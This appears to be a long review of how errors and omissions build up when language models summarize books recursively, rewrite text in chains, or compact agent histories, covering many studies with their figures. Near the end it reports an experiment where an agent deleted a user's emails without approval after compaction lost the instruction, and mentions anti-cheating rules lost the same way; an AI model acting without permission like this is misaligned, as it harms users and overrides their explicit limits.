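The clearest case of lost context is in *Pride and Prejudice*. In one passage, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that the request is for a dance, but the leaf call did not have that text and wrote that it was for "her hand in marriage". A labeler with the same passage would have had no strong reason to object, because the phrase usually refers to marriage. Ought's judges made the same kind of mistake when they inferred the age of film characters from a few quotes.

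The summary of *Romeo and Juliet* has a worse error, because it changes the plot. It says that Romeo buys poison to kill Juliet, when he buys it to kill himself. After buying it, he tells the poison to come with him to Juliet's grave, "for there must I use thee", and that line alone does not rule out the misreading. The error passed through the composition steps and took up about a tenth of the final summary.

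GPT-3 could in principle have corrected this from memory, since OpenAI notes that its published examples came from the model's training data. The model did use such knowledge in other summaries. One correctly identified Leia as Anakin Skywalker's daughter, though the passage did not mention it. But a summary of a prequel to *The Hunger Games* included characters from the original trilogy who do not appear in the prequel. And when Wu and colleagues changed the names in a Harry Potter book, the model still replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort" instead of the character's new name.

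### Whether the number of levels was to blame

The main evidence that errors compound is that whole-book summaries got much lower ratings than summaries at any single step. Wu and colleagues call this unsurprising, because errors from every level count against the final summary. But they did not measure how many errors each level added, and the two sets of ratings were based on different standards.

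Labelers compared single-step summaries with their direct input, but those rating whole-book summaries had read the book. Suppose every composition step were perfect and the only errors were leaf misreadings like the one in *Pride and Prejudice*. The leaves would get good ratings because they are reasonable readings of their passages, and so would the composition steps because they match their inputs. The whole-book summary would get a poor rating because its labeler knows the scene was a dance. Ratings would therefore fall sharply between the single steps and the whole book, even though no level above the leaves had added an error.

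Raters could also find more missing from whole-book summaries, because these compress the text far more. A leaf summary has up to 128 tokens to cover 600 tokens of text, while the final summary has at most 384 tokens for a book of about 120,000. Even a skilled writer would have to omit things some readers consider essential at that length. This must explain some of the gap between the ratings, although labelers had instructions to take length into account and human summaries of similar length got much higher ratings.

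Measuring what each level contributed would have required people who had read the book to rate the summaries at heights 0, 1, 2 and 3 by the same standard. It would also have been useful to test a summary made in a single call with the whole book as input. Neither test was practical in 2021, because the first would have taken far more of the readers' time and the second would have needed a context window about 60 times larger.

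Other observations are more direct, though none gives an error rate. Wu and colleagues found that labelers agreed less about which of two summaries was better when the input summaries were less coherent. They also report that input quality fell toward the top of the tree. If so, poor sub-answers made the next summary worse and also made the labelers' judgments of it less reliable, so the training signal was weakest where the summaries most needed improvement.

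The model also had to work with inputs unlike those it had trained on. Its training examples at height 1 and above contained summaries that an earlier version of the model had written. After training, it wrote different summaries, which became the inputs to the next level. Wu and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift, since the model itself causes the change in its inputs. They expected the shift to be worst late in the book and especially near the top of the tree, where the most model-written text has accumulated, but they did not measure it. They did observe that more training at height 0 usually led to better ratings at height 1, which is good evidence that a composition step depends on the quality of its sub-answers.

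Training on the upper levels of the tree gave disappointing results, though it should help if errors build up toward the top. A model trained only on the first subtree, which goes no higher than height 1, summarized whole books about as well as one trained on all levels. On BookSum, a separate set of books with reference summaries, the first-subtree model scored slightly higher on the most basic measure of shared words, at 43.19 against 41.51. Additional training on the whole tree made the largest model worse.

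This result has several possible explanations. The steps are so similar that skill at merging leaf summaries may carry over to merging summaries higher in the tree. The labelers' judgments at the higher levels may have been too noisy for the model to learn much from them. Or the balance of training may have been wrong, since leaves made up only about a third of the practice tasks but about 200 of the 224 steps in an average tree. The best model trained on the whole tree had become worse at the lower levels and better at the higher ones. That trade-off does not explain the later decline, because the last model had worse ratings at every height. Wu and colleagues had no good explanation for the decline and could not rule out a bug. The comparison shows that training higher up was difficult, but it is weak evidence of how many errors the higher steps add once training is over.

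### Answering questions from the summaries

Wu and colleagues also tested whether their model's summaries contained the answers to questions about the books. The questions came from NarrativeQA, a collection covering books and film scripts, with answers that people wrote from Wikipedia plot summaries. They gave the summaries, without the original text, to UnifiedQA, a separate question-answering model with 3 billion parameters.

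OpenAI compared two versions of the summary from the same trees. One was the final summary, at depth 0, and the other was the set of depth-1 summaries that the last composition step merges. The depth-1 text scored 21.03 on ROUGE-L and the final summary scored 18.47. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with the reference answer. The depth-1 text also scored higher on the three other measures.

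This comparison comes closest to measuring the effect of one level, because everything below the last step is identical. But the depth-1 text is also longer, averaging 719 tokens on the BookSum books, while a final summary could have at most 384 and was usually closer to 192. A text two to four times as long will answer more questions, even if the shorter one is flawless. The scores therefore show how much is lost by shortening the text once more, and they would be much the same if the last step had never written a false statement. A fair test would hold the length constant, for example by comparing the final summary with a 200-token summary written directly from a lower level.

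The scores can't be converted into the survival rate from the path formula either. A question-answering model with no summary still gets some points by guessing, so 18.47 out of 21.03 does not mean that 88% of the facts survived. The size of the summarizing model had a larger effect than the last level did. When that model had 6 billion parameters instead of 175 billion, the depth-1 text scored only 17.01. Smaller question-answering models also did much worse with the same summaries. Other systems, which searched the full text for relevant passages, had already reached 32.0. OpenAI amended the announcement's original claim about NarrativeQA after learning of this earlier work.

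In a smaller experiment, Wu and colleagues kept the tree of calls but added a question to the input at every node, with an instruction to answer it from the passage or, failing that, to summarize whatever was relevant. They read 100 of the final outputs themselves and found that 29 of the 100 questions could be answered correctly and another 8 partly or by inference. From the ordinary final summaries, 10 could be answered correctly and another 12 partly or by inference.

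| Calls received the question | Correct answer available | Partial or inferable answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10 | 12 | 78 |
| Yes | 29 | 8 | 63 |

The number of levels was the same in both cases, so a shallower tree can't explain the extra 19 correct answers. They are more likely to come from better choices about what to keep. There is no reason for a leaf call summarizing a chapter to mention the color of a coat, but it will if the question is about the coat, and so will every call above it. In the path formula, the question raised the chance that each step would keep the right fact. Many of the omissions in the ordinary summaries therefore happened because the calls had no information about what would matter later, and a tree of the same depth could avoid them when the calls included the question.

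The sample was small and the researchers judged their own system's answers, but a difference of 19 in 100 is too large to be due to chance. The model may not have caused many of the remaining failures, because a substantial share of the questions in NarrativeQA seemed to be about a different book from the one supplied. The method also required running the whole tree again for each new question, so 30 questions about an average book would take over 6,700 calls. A summary would take 224 calls, and the question-answering model could then use it for all 30 questions.

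### Letting the steps consult the book

To remedy this, Wu and colleagues suggested making the task at each composition step to summarize the part of the book that the step covers, with the lower-level summaries only as an aid. A labeler who found those summaries contradictory or confusing could then go back to the original text. So could the model, particularly if it could ask questions about the text. A summary that repeated a leaf's mistake would count as wrong, so the reward would no longer favor passing errors on.

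OpenAI's researchers expected that consulting the source text could help with accumulated errors, but they did not try it. Their models' context windows had too little room for the text, and the change would have complicated the software and made the labelers' work harder. Later summarizers have tested the idea.

A member of the project proposed a different improvement in an online discussion soon after the announcement. If a character appears in the second chapter but not in the summary of the first, the call working on the second chapter should be able to find out who the character is by querying a call that has processed the first. In the fixed tree, information went up and, in short summaries, sideways to later calls, but never back down in response to a query. The same person expected the fixed tree to produce worse summaries than training a model on whole books, and thought in retrospect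 that the team should probably have started with more complicated ways of splitting the task. The simple tree was a first attempt at supervision in which human work hardly grows with the length of the book.

The tree did make some errors easier to find. OpenAI points out that a reader can trace an event in the final summary down through the levels to the passage it came from. A reader who does this for Romeo's poison will reach the verse and see the mistake. But tracing only works for statements in the summary, so a reader who doesn't know that Obama was president can't use it to discover that the summary left this out.

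Much of this experiment is now out of date. A context window of a million tokens holds about eight books of the experiment's average length, so a novel no longer needs a tree. A developer who still prefers a tree can make each leaf a whole chapter. With the full chapter of *Pride and Prejudice*, the model would have the information it needed to recognize the dance. Composition steps can receive the source text along with the summaries. Researchers can also compare a tree with a single call on the same book, which was not possible in the 2021 experiment.

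Larger context windows help less with the final summary, because a few hundred tokens still have to leave out nearly everything in a novel. They also don't reduce the time a person needs to read the book. The task was split because labelers needed 12 hours per book, and a developer who wants people to check a model's summaries against the source still has to give them that much time or divide the checking into smaller parts.

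## Later book summarizers: merging summaries and returning to the source text

OpenAI had trained a model specifically to summarize books, but by 2023 developers could instead give a general-purpose model such as GPT-4 written instructions for each step. Researchers therefore began to compare ways of arranging the steps. A summary can make false claims, omit important information, or be incoherent, meaning hard to follow. Readers can notice incoherence without having read the book. The three faults need separate scores because a change that reduces one often leaves another untouched or makes it worse.

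### A tree and a chain over the same hundred books

In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared hierarchical merging with incremental updating on 100 books that averaged 190,000 tokens and had been published within the previous year. They found no summaries of the books online, so GPT-4 was unlikely to have memorized any. In the main comparison, GPT-4 processed each book in chunks of 4,096 tokens, about 46 per book.

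Chang and colleagues' merging procedure is close to OpenAI's, with each merge taking as many neighboring summaries as will fit in the context window. In the updating procedure, GPT-4 kept adding material to the running summary and rarely removed any, so they added a prompt to compress the summary whenever it became too long.

The tree has few levels, so a fact from the first chunk passes through about three calls, compared with about 46, plus any compressions, in the chain. The fact is therefore more likely to be lost in the chain, but every call there has a summary of the story so far, while a leaf call in the tree has only its own chunk.

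Four experienced proofreaders each read the summaries of 25 books, marked every confusing passage and wrote a question explaining what confused them. They did not read the books. They marked 840 passages in the updated summaries and 353 in the merged ones. When the proofreaders later checked a set of one another's marks, they agreed with about 80%. Chang and colleagues sorted the problems into eight types:

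| Problem | Updating, per 100 sentences | Merging, per 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Person, place or object not explained | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| Event not explained | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Reason or motive missing | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Sudden jump in time or perspective | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Repetition | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Irrelevant detail | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Contradiction | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Language error | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Chang and colleagues call the first three types omissions, but they cover only omissions that leave a visible gap. In one summary, "a mysterious man" introduces the main character to a belief system, and the proofreader asked who he was. If the summary had dropped both the man and the belief system, nobody would have marked anything. The table therefore measures incoherence and can't show which procedure kept more of the book or produced more false claims.

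### More detail, less coherence

The same proofreaders also compared the two summaries of each book side by side. They preferred the updated summary for its level of detail in 83 cases and the merged one in 11. They preferred the merged summary for structure (59 to 35), for logic (53 to 38), and overall (54 to 44). Some chose the more detailed summary overall even though it was harder to follow.

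The preference for detail is not necessarily evidence against the path formula, which predicts that a long chain will lose most of its input, because a summary can be full of detail from the later chapters and still have lost the early ones. Length may also have affected the preference. The updated summaries had roughly 38 sentences each and the merged ones 28, as estimated from the numbers of marks and the error rates.

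Miyazato, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured omissions more directly in *BookAsSumQA*. They limited every summary to 300 tokens and tested whether a model could use it to answer questions about important relationships in the book. Across 30 older novels, merging scored slightly higher on ROUGE-1, which counts the words an answer shares with the reference answer. With GPT-4o mini, the scores were 22.5 for merging and 21.9 without it.

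The results by book length are more relevant to compounding. Scores for books of over 200,000 words were lower than for books of under 20,000, by 5.2 points with merging and 4.9 with updating. With chunks of a fixed size, the longer books would make the chain at least ten times longer but add only a level or so to the tree, so if errors compounded at each step, the score for updating should have fallen far more. The similar declines suggest that the main problem was fitting a longer book into the same 300 tokens. The test is imprecise, though, because shared words are a rough measure of whether an answer is right, and the models may already have known these novels.

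To test more models, Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 look for the eight problems in each sentence of a summary. The BooookScore is the percentage of sentences with no problem. The proofreaders agreed with 78% of GPT-4's marks, nearly the same percentage as for human marks. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, merging scored higher than updating for GPT-4 (89.1 to 82.5), GPT-3.5 Turbo (84.2 to 67.0), and the open model Mixtral (81.5 to 64.5).

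Claude 2 could also take chunks of 88,000 tokens, which reduced the chain from about 93 calls to three:

| Claude 2's chunk size | Merging | Updating |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 91.1 | 78.6 |
| 88,000 tokens | 90.3 | 90.9 |

Updating gained 12 points, and its disadvantage disappeared. This is good evidence that a long series of revisions harms coherence, although larger chunks may also have helped by giving each call more of the story at once. The harm was still far smaller than simple compounding would produce. If each update had permanently spoiled 1% of the remaining good sentences, only about 39% would have been left after 93 calls.

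Merging did not benefit from larger chunks, but this is weak evidence about the effect of tree depth. Claude 2's context window could hold about 93 short summaries at once, so its trees for both chunk sizes probably had only one level of merging. The larger chunks did change what the summaries left out. For *A History of Burning*, a novel about several generations of an Indian family in Uganda, Claude 2 with large chunks omitted the entire story of the first generation and concentrated on the end of the book, an imbalance that BooookScore does not penalize.

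### Checking claims with people who had read the book

Counting false claims in a book summary is expensive because it requires someone who knows the book. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired 14 people who had already read recent novels for pleasure. Five models summarized 26 books by hierarchical merging, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers marked each claim as faithful to the book, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and commented on each summary as a whole, which took each reader about 11 hours per book.

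| Model | Chunk size in tokens | Claims faithful to the book | Summaries criticized for omissions | Summaries criticized for chronology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 72% | 85% | 50% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 69% | 65% | 62% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78% | 65% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 78% | 81% | 36% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 91% | 52% | 33% |

The average book had 121,000 tokens, so GPT-4 had to merge about 60 chunk summaries, GPT-4 Turbo merged two, and Claude 3 Opus usually had the whole book in one call. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had practically equal shares of faithful claims, though GPT-4 Turbo should have done much better if merging were the main source of false claims. GPT-4 Turbo drew more complaints about omissions but fewer about the order of events, the measure closest to coherence. Claude 3 Opus did best on all three measures, but it was also a newer model from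 another company, so its results can't be attributed to the lack of merging.

Most false claims were about events or the state of a character or relationship. In one summary, the mother of a dead writer confronts the woman who sold her daughter's manuscript, a scene that does not occur in the novel. About half of the false claims did not contradict any single sentence in the book and took indirect reasoning to refute. Readers faulted at least one claim in 125 of the 130 summaries.

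Between a third and two thirds of each model's summaries lacked key events, and GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral each left an important character out of 23% of theirs. At least a fifth of Claude 3 Opus's summaries gave too much weight to the ending, whereas OpenAI's labelers had complained of too much space for the early parts. Which parts of a book are covered poorly therefore seems to depend on the model and the method.

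These figures for omissions come from free comments, so they count only the omissions that readers happened to mention. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (Lee, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measures omissions more systematically. It lists the key facts of 16 novels at three levels of detail, from broad to specific, and counts how many of them a model's summary includes. Its automatic judgments matched those of human experts over 90% of the time.

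Automating the check for false claims proved harder. Kim and colleagues gave models single claims to verify and graded them by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a checker finds most of the false claims and raises few false alarms. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.26 on false claims when given the passages that the human readers had quoted as evidence. Given as much of the book as would fit, it scored 0.39 and Claude 3 Opus scored 0.58. The quotes were accurate and relevant, but they were often not enough to judge the claim without the surrounding story. Ought's judges had the same problem with film reviews.

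### Where the false claims began

OpenAI's 2021 ratings did not rule out that every serious error began in a leaf call and that the composition steps only passed it on. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) kept the intermediate summaries needed to settle this. It used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to write new summaries of 22 of the same books, with chunks of 2,048 tokens. In the final summaries, 14% of 734 claims lacked full support in the book.

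VeriTrail is a program that uses a language model to trace a claim down the tree. It first looks for support in the summaries that went into the final merge, then in the chunk summaries below them, and then in the book. If the merged summaries support a claim but the chunk summaries don't, the first round of merging introduced the error.

| Height | Average number of calls per book | Share of traced false claims that began there |
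|---|---|---|
| 0 (chunk summaries) | 67 | 20% |
| 1 (first merge) | 2.7 | 47% |
| 2 (final merge) | 1 | 32% |

About four fifths of these false claims began in merges. If they are typical of all the false claims, then leaf calls made about 3% of the claims in an average final summary false, the first merge another 7% and the final merge another 4% or 5%. In the path formula, each merge would then keep a claim correct about 93% to 95% of the time. A third level of merging would probably have made more claims false.

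Metropolitansky and Larson ran 13 versions of the checker, and each correctly traced about 24 false claims on average, many of them presumably the same ones. With so few claims, the 47% could easily be 30% or 65%. The method also works backward from the final summary, so it can't count leaf errors that a merge corrected or dropped. Leaf calls may have made many more mistakes than the table shows, and how often merges repaired them is unknown.

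The type of step may matter as much as its height in the hierarchy. Metropolitansky and Larson also traced errors in GraphRAG, a system that answered questions about 1,479 news articles in five stages of model-written text. The third stage introduced 41% of the false claims and the last stage 22%, so later stages did not always introduce more errors.

Keeping the intermediate summaries also helped find errors. On its stricter setting, VeriTrail caught 71% of the false claims in the book summaries, and 76% of the claims it rejected were unsupported. Given the whole book in one call, Gemini 1.5 Pro caught 31% of the false claims and GPT-4.1 Mini caught 18%. VeriTrail ran on a different model, GPT-4o, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the result favors the old argument for decomposition as a form of supervision, since a series of small comparisons found more of the errors than a single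 call with the whole book.

### Sending source passages up the tree

In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) start from the claim that recursive merging can amplify hallucinations, meaning statements with no basis in the source. They tested a remedy that adds passages of the original text to the input of the merging steps. Their experiments do not test the claim itself, because they scored only the final summaries and did not measure errors at each level.

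Ou and Lapata tried three ways of choosing the passages. In the first, a separate program trained for the purpose extracts the most important sentences from each chunk. In the second, the model summarizes the chunk, and a search program retrieves the passages that best match that summary. In the third, the model cites numbered passages as it writes, and the system keeps the ones it cites most.

They also tried two ways of using the passages. "Replace" discards the intermediate summaries and sends only the passages up the tree. "Support" sends both, so the model can refine the summaries using the passages as evidence. The three ways of choosing passages and two ways of using them give six combinations.

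This method is a limited version of OpenAI's suggestion that composition steps should consult the book, because above the leaves it chooses only from passages that the level below selected. A merge can use a selected passage to correct a misreading, but it can't recover an event that both the chunk summary and the selected passages left out.

Ou and Lapata tested the method on 151 sets of US federal court documents, averaging 156,000 tokens, and 194 books published after 2022, averaging 133,000. Both came with summaries by human experts. They used the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and split the texts into chunks of 8,000 tokens, giving about 20 leaves for an average court case and 17 for an average book.

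Two of their measures separate false claims from omissions fairly well. AlignScore rates how well the source text supports the summary, so it should fall when a summary makes false claims, but it is indifferent to what the summary leaves out. PRISMA splits the model's summary and the expert's summary into single facts and measures how far they match in both directions. A missing key fact lowers it, and so does a false or unimportant one. None of the measures addresses coherence. These are the results for the larger model:

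| Method | AlignScore, court cases | AlignScore, books | PRISMA, court cases | PRISMA, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call, text cut to fit | 77.6 | 57.9 | 41.5 | 35.2 |
| Plain merging | 76.3 | 57.8 | 48.2 | 42.2 |
| Merging with citations | 82.7 | 59.2 | 47.3 | 38.8 |
| Extract, support | 79.0 | 58.5 | 49.7 | 45.6 |
| Retrieve, support | 78.8 | 59.3 | 49.8 | 44.3 |
| Cite, support | 83.9 | 57.0 | 46.8 | 40.8 |
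| Extract, replace | 79.9 | 59.7 | 42.7 | 23.5 |
| Retrieve, replace | 80.3 | 66.7 | 43.8 | 25.4 |
| Cite, replace | 85.8 | 78.4 | 40.6 | 21.8 |

Extracting sentences and using them as support worked best overall. Compared with plain merging, it raised PRISMA by 3.4 points on books and 1.5 on court cases. With the smaller model, the gains were 1.4 and 2.0. These gains are modest, and AlignScore on books hardly changed, so much of the benefit may have come from including the right events rather than avoiding false claims.

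Replacing the summaries with cited passages raised AlignScore on books by more than 20 points and lowered PRISMA by about the same amount. The resulting summaries stayed close to the text but covered the wrong things, such as casual dialogue and scene descriptions. A summary can cover several events in the space a passage takes to describe one. When Ou and Lapata let each merge take in 32,000 tokens of retrieved passages instead of 8,000, the smaller model's PRISMA score on books rose from 23.3 to 27.9, still well below the 38.4 it reached with both summaries and passages.

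A manual check casts doubt on the AlignScore results. Ou and Lapata checked the claims in five summaries of one novel, *Things We Hide from the Light*, against the book. With extracted sentences as support, 73% of the claims were correct, compared with 59% for plain merging. With extracted sentences as replacements, only 49% were correct, although AlignScore had rated that method slightly above the others in the check. Ou and Lapata suggest that the disconnected sentences confused the model. The percentages for the first two methods would fit 22 claims per summary, which would make the difference between them three claims in one book.

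### One call for the whole text

The first row of that table is close to the comparison that OpenAI could not make in 2021. Llama 3.1 has a window of 128,000 tokens, so the single call received nearly all of an average book and about four fifths of an average court case. With the larger model, plain merging beat the single call by about 7 points on PRISMA for both kinds of text, and the two methods' AlignScores were within about a point of each other. Merging kept more of what the experts thought important, with no clear increase in false claims. With the smaller model, merging lowered AlignScore from 60.7 to 55.8 on books and from 79.3 to 72.9 on court cases, so amplified hallucination may be more of a problem for weaker models.

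On short texts, a single call usually produces better summaries than merging or updating. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, had GPT-4o summarize sets of five or ten documents, which averaged between 800 and 7,600 words in total. Merging and updating both produced less faithful summaries than a single prompt on every dataset. Summaries made by updating were often faithful to the first or last document but neglected those in between. Chang and colleagues also got better results from a single call on science-fiction stories of 4,000 to 6,000 words. GPT-4's summaries scored 14.9 on ROUGE-L from a single call, 13.7 from updating in chunks of 512 tokens, and 13.2 from updating in chunks of 256.

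This pattern fits the rule that splitting helps only when a direct attempt is likely enough to fail. GPT-4o could handle a few thousand words directly, so the extra steps only added chances for error. Llama 3.1 needed nearly its entire context window for a novel, and summarizing in a tree was better at picking out the important content. The text length at which splitting starts to help should increase as models improve, and models from 2026 are far stronger than any of these.

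A model may not make good use of a book even when given the full text. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from the full text of 25 well-known books with summaries they wrote from memory. The full-text summaries were better overall, but for some books, including *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*, the summaries from memory were better in many of the comparisons. A model's memory of a famous book can therefore raise its score whether it summarizes the book in a single call or recursively, and single-call summaries are an imperfect standard for judging recursive ones.

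In *SPD-RAG*, by Akay, Kartal and colleagues (2026), a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better with all the text in one call, though the task was answering questions about sets of financial reports or academic papers, not summarizing books. It scored 68.0 out of 100 when given all 200,000 to 250,000 tokens at once. When separate calls searched each document and Gemini 2.5 Pro combined their findings, the score was 58.1, at 38% of the cost. The system could merge findings recursively, but they always fit into one call, so the ten-point loss occurred with only one round of merging. Some of the loss may not be due to splitting, because the calls that searched the documents used a cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and received only selected excerpts.

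## The same text summarized or rewritten many times in a row

Deeper trees usually cover more text and compress it more heavily, so a bad final answer can have several causes. A chain of rewrites removes most of these causes. A model rewrites a short text, then rewrites its own output dozens of times, so the task and the amount of text stay roughly the same and only the number of passes changes. Researchers can also compare every version with the original by the same standard, which nobody did for the levels of OpenAI's book summaries.

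A chain is still an imperfect model of a tree. Each call in a chain has only one input, so there are no neighboring sub-answers that could expose a mistake, and mistakes should be corrected less often than in a merge. A model that only translates or rephrases also doesn't have to decide what to leave out, whereas a summarizer does.

### A hundred translations

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small open models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. The texts were 100 to 200 words long and came from books, film scripts and news articles. They measured factual loss with FActScore, which splits a text into single facts and has another model, here Claude 3.5 Sonnet, check each one against the original. The score is the share of facts that the original supports, so it falls when a version contains false statements but not when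 it leaves something out.

In one news item, a truck driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After two passes through Thai, Llama 3.1 8B still had the story nearly right. After ten, a bus had been fined $50,000. After 50, the bus was getting $50,000 in compensation because a rock had hit it, and after 100 the compensation went to a small car. The pounds had become dollars by the tenth pass and were still dollars at the hundredth, because later calls didn't have the original text to correct the error.

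How fast the score fell depended heavily on the language. On news articles, Llama's score fell about 4.5 times as fast with Thai as with French, and Mistral 7B's fell more than five times as fast. The published averages are useful for ranking the chains, but they can't be the loss per pass, because Mistral's figure for Thai is 0.038, and a score that starts at 1 and loses 0.038 on every pass would reach zero within 27 passes.

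Chains that went through several languages before returning to English lost nearly everything within ten passes:

| Other languages | Models | Translations per pass | Score after 10 passes | Score after 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, Thai | Llama, Mistral | 3 | 0.063 | 0.04 |
| French, Thai | Llama, Mistral, Gemma | 3 | 0.075 | 0.04 |
| French, Thai, Chinese, German | Llama, Mistral | 5 | 0.054 | 0.04 |

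If the score fell from 1 to 0.054 over ten passes at a constant rate, each pass lost about 25% of the remaining facts. At that rate almost nothing would be left by pass 100, yet the score was still 0.04. The curve levels off, as it does in the repair formula, but this is weak evidence of repair because little was left to lose after ten passes, and a few vague facts, such as that an accident happened, would probably match the original by chance.

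Rephrasing 30 news articles in English produced a steadier loss, which had not clearly leveled off by pass 100. Llama kept the most facts, and a chain that mixed all three models kept the fewest.

Temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, affected both how fast the score fell and whether it levelled off. With Llama and French, the score kept falling at a temperature of 1. At a temperature near zero, it dropped slightly in the first two passes and then levelled off. At that setting the model nearly always picks its most probable token, so once a pass returns a text unchanged, every later pass will too.

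A prompt that forbade adding, omitting or modifying any detail preserved more facts than one that only asked for a translation.

Mohamed and colleagues' temperature test supports the claim that the first passes distort the text, but later ones may add no further distortion if the model reaches a version that it no longer changes. This is narrower than their conclusion that distortion is unavoidable. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so how quickly the text degraded is a poor guide to how current models would perform.

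### Texts that drift toward a typical version

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps with six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B. The tasks were to rephrase a text, take inspiration from it or continue it. Each model did each task on 20 starting texts, five times per text. The researchers measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts were at each step, but didn't check facts.

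They then fitted a straight line that predicts a property's final value from its starting value:

final value = m + k × starting value

If k is between −1 and 1, each run of the chain brings the property closer to m/(1 − k), which they call an attractor. Its strength is 1 − k. For example, if k is 0.2, two texts that start 10 points apart are 2 points apart after one run of the chain. The repair formula has the same form, with s in place of m and r − s in place of k.

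Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor. Toxicity had the strongest attractor, and in most chains toxicity quickly fell to nearly zero. Looser instructions made attraction stronger, so texts converged most when models continued them and least when models rephrased them. In a test with Llama 3 8B, a higher temperature strengthened attraction for rephrasing texts and taking inspiration from them, but not for continuing them, perhaps because that task already left so much freedom.

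A flat curve here therefore means that information has been lost, whereas in the repair formula it means that repairs balance new errors. When texts that started out different all end up equally polite and equally long, the final version no longer shows how its original differed from the others in politeness or length.

Results after one step were also a poor predictor of results after many. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step, but Llama's was much less toxic after nine.

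*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that over 15 rounds of paraphrasing, both open and commercial models stopped producing new versions and began to alternate among a few recurring ones. This happened across models, text lengths and prompts, and switching models or prompts along the way disrupted it only slightly. A text in an exact cycle can't lose any more facts, though it may have lost some before the cycle began. This is hard to reconcile with the steady loss in Mohamed and colleagues' rephrasing chains. The difference could be due to the choice of models, or the versions could recur only approximately, so that details still change, but neither experiment can determine the reason.

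### Agents that summarize their own history

The most common chain of summaries in practice comes from compaction. An agent, a model that uses tools such as a code editor to work through a long task, builds up a history of messages and results. When the history nears the limit of the context window, the software has a model summarize it and replaces it with the summary. After more work, the software repeats the process, this time summarizing the earlier summary along with the new history. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) lists Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor among the agents that work this way.

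It also points out that compaction happens before the next request arrives, so the summary can't be tailored to what the user will ask. OpenAI's book summaries had the same weakness when the summarization calls did not include the question.

Even a single compaction can drop an important instruction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told to. In 100 sessions, it never deleted anything before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. Restating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13, so a missing instruction was not the only cause.

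In larger tests, mostly with histories of about 100,000 tokens, the summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. With histories of 220,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the kind of history and the prompt. Retention reached about 90% on one dataset with histories of 10,000 tokens, but it fell as the input grew, even though the length of the summary hardly changed.

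Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, also found that summary length grew much more slowly than input length in four open models. Summaries averaged 981 tokens (48% of the original) for inputs of about 2,000 tokens, and 3,015 tokens (3%) for inputs of about 98,000. Asking for a very detailed summary instead of a concise one made little difference. Ten summaries of the same history also had less in common with one another when the history was longer.

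A lost detail matters only if the agent needs it later. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) tested this with search, coding and office tasks that an agent reliably solved with its full history. When the agent had a compacted history instead, it solved 56.7% of the tasks on average across the models tested as summarizers, and 68.5% with the best model's summaries. Anyone measuring repeated compaction has to allow for losses of this size on the first pass.

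### What survives repeated compaction

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, planted 20 project decisions in a conversation of 88 turns. They chose decisions that a model would be unlikely to guess, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three. They then compacted the conversation, let more work happen, and compacted again. These are averages over five runs:

| Compactions | Total compression | Decisions still correct | Share kept from the round before |
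|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 times | 91% | 91% |
| 2 | 17 times | 62% | 68% |
| 3 | 31 times | 46% | 74% |

If each round had kept 91%, as the first did, 83% would have been left after two rounds and 75% after three. The actual loss was faster. But compression also rose with the number of rounds, and each new summary had to make room for new work. To isolate the effect of repetition, Zahn and Chana would have had to compress the same material 31-fold in one step and compare the results.

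Input length also helps explain why their first compaction did so much better than the 17% that Wang and colleagues measured. The conversation had 23,000 characters, or roughly 6,000 tokens, and 91% is close to Wang and colleagues' best results with 10,000 tokens. One pass over a very long history can therefore do more damage than three passes over a short one.

In another test, Zahn and Chana compressed 2,000 facts about drugs to about 3,000 characters in one step. When tested on 20 of the facts, the model gave the right answer for eight and some form of "I don't know" for the other 12. The summary can't have preserved 40% of all the facts, because 800 facts would have had fewer than four characters each. The absence of wrong answers is more informative, and it fits the earlier argument that omissions are the main danger in a long series of summaries. Zahn and Chana propose keeping facts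 in an external database instead, so they have an interest in showing that compaction fails.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) followed much longer chains. Its agents had to rebuild a program from scratch without copying the original, wrapping it in new code or using the internet. These three rules against cheating appeared only in the first message, so an agent had them after a compaction only if the summary restated them. The summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.

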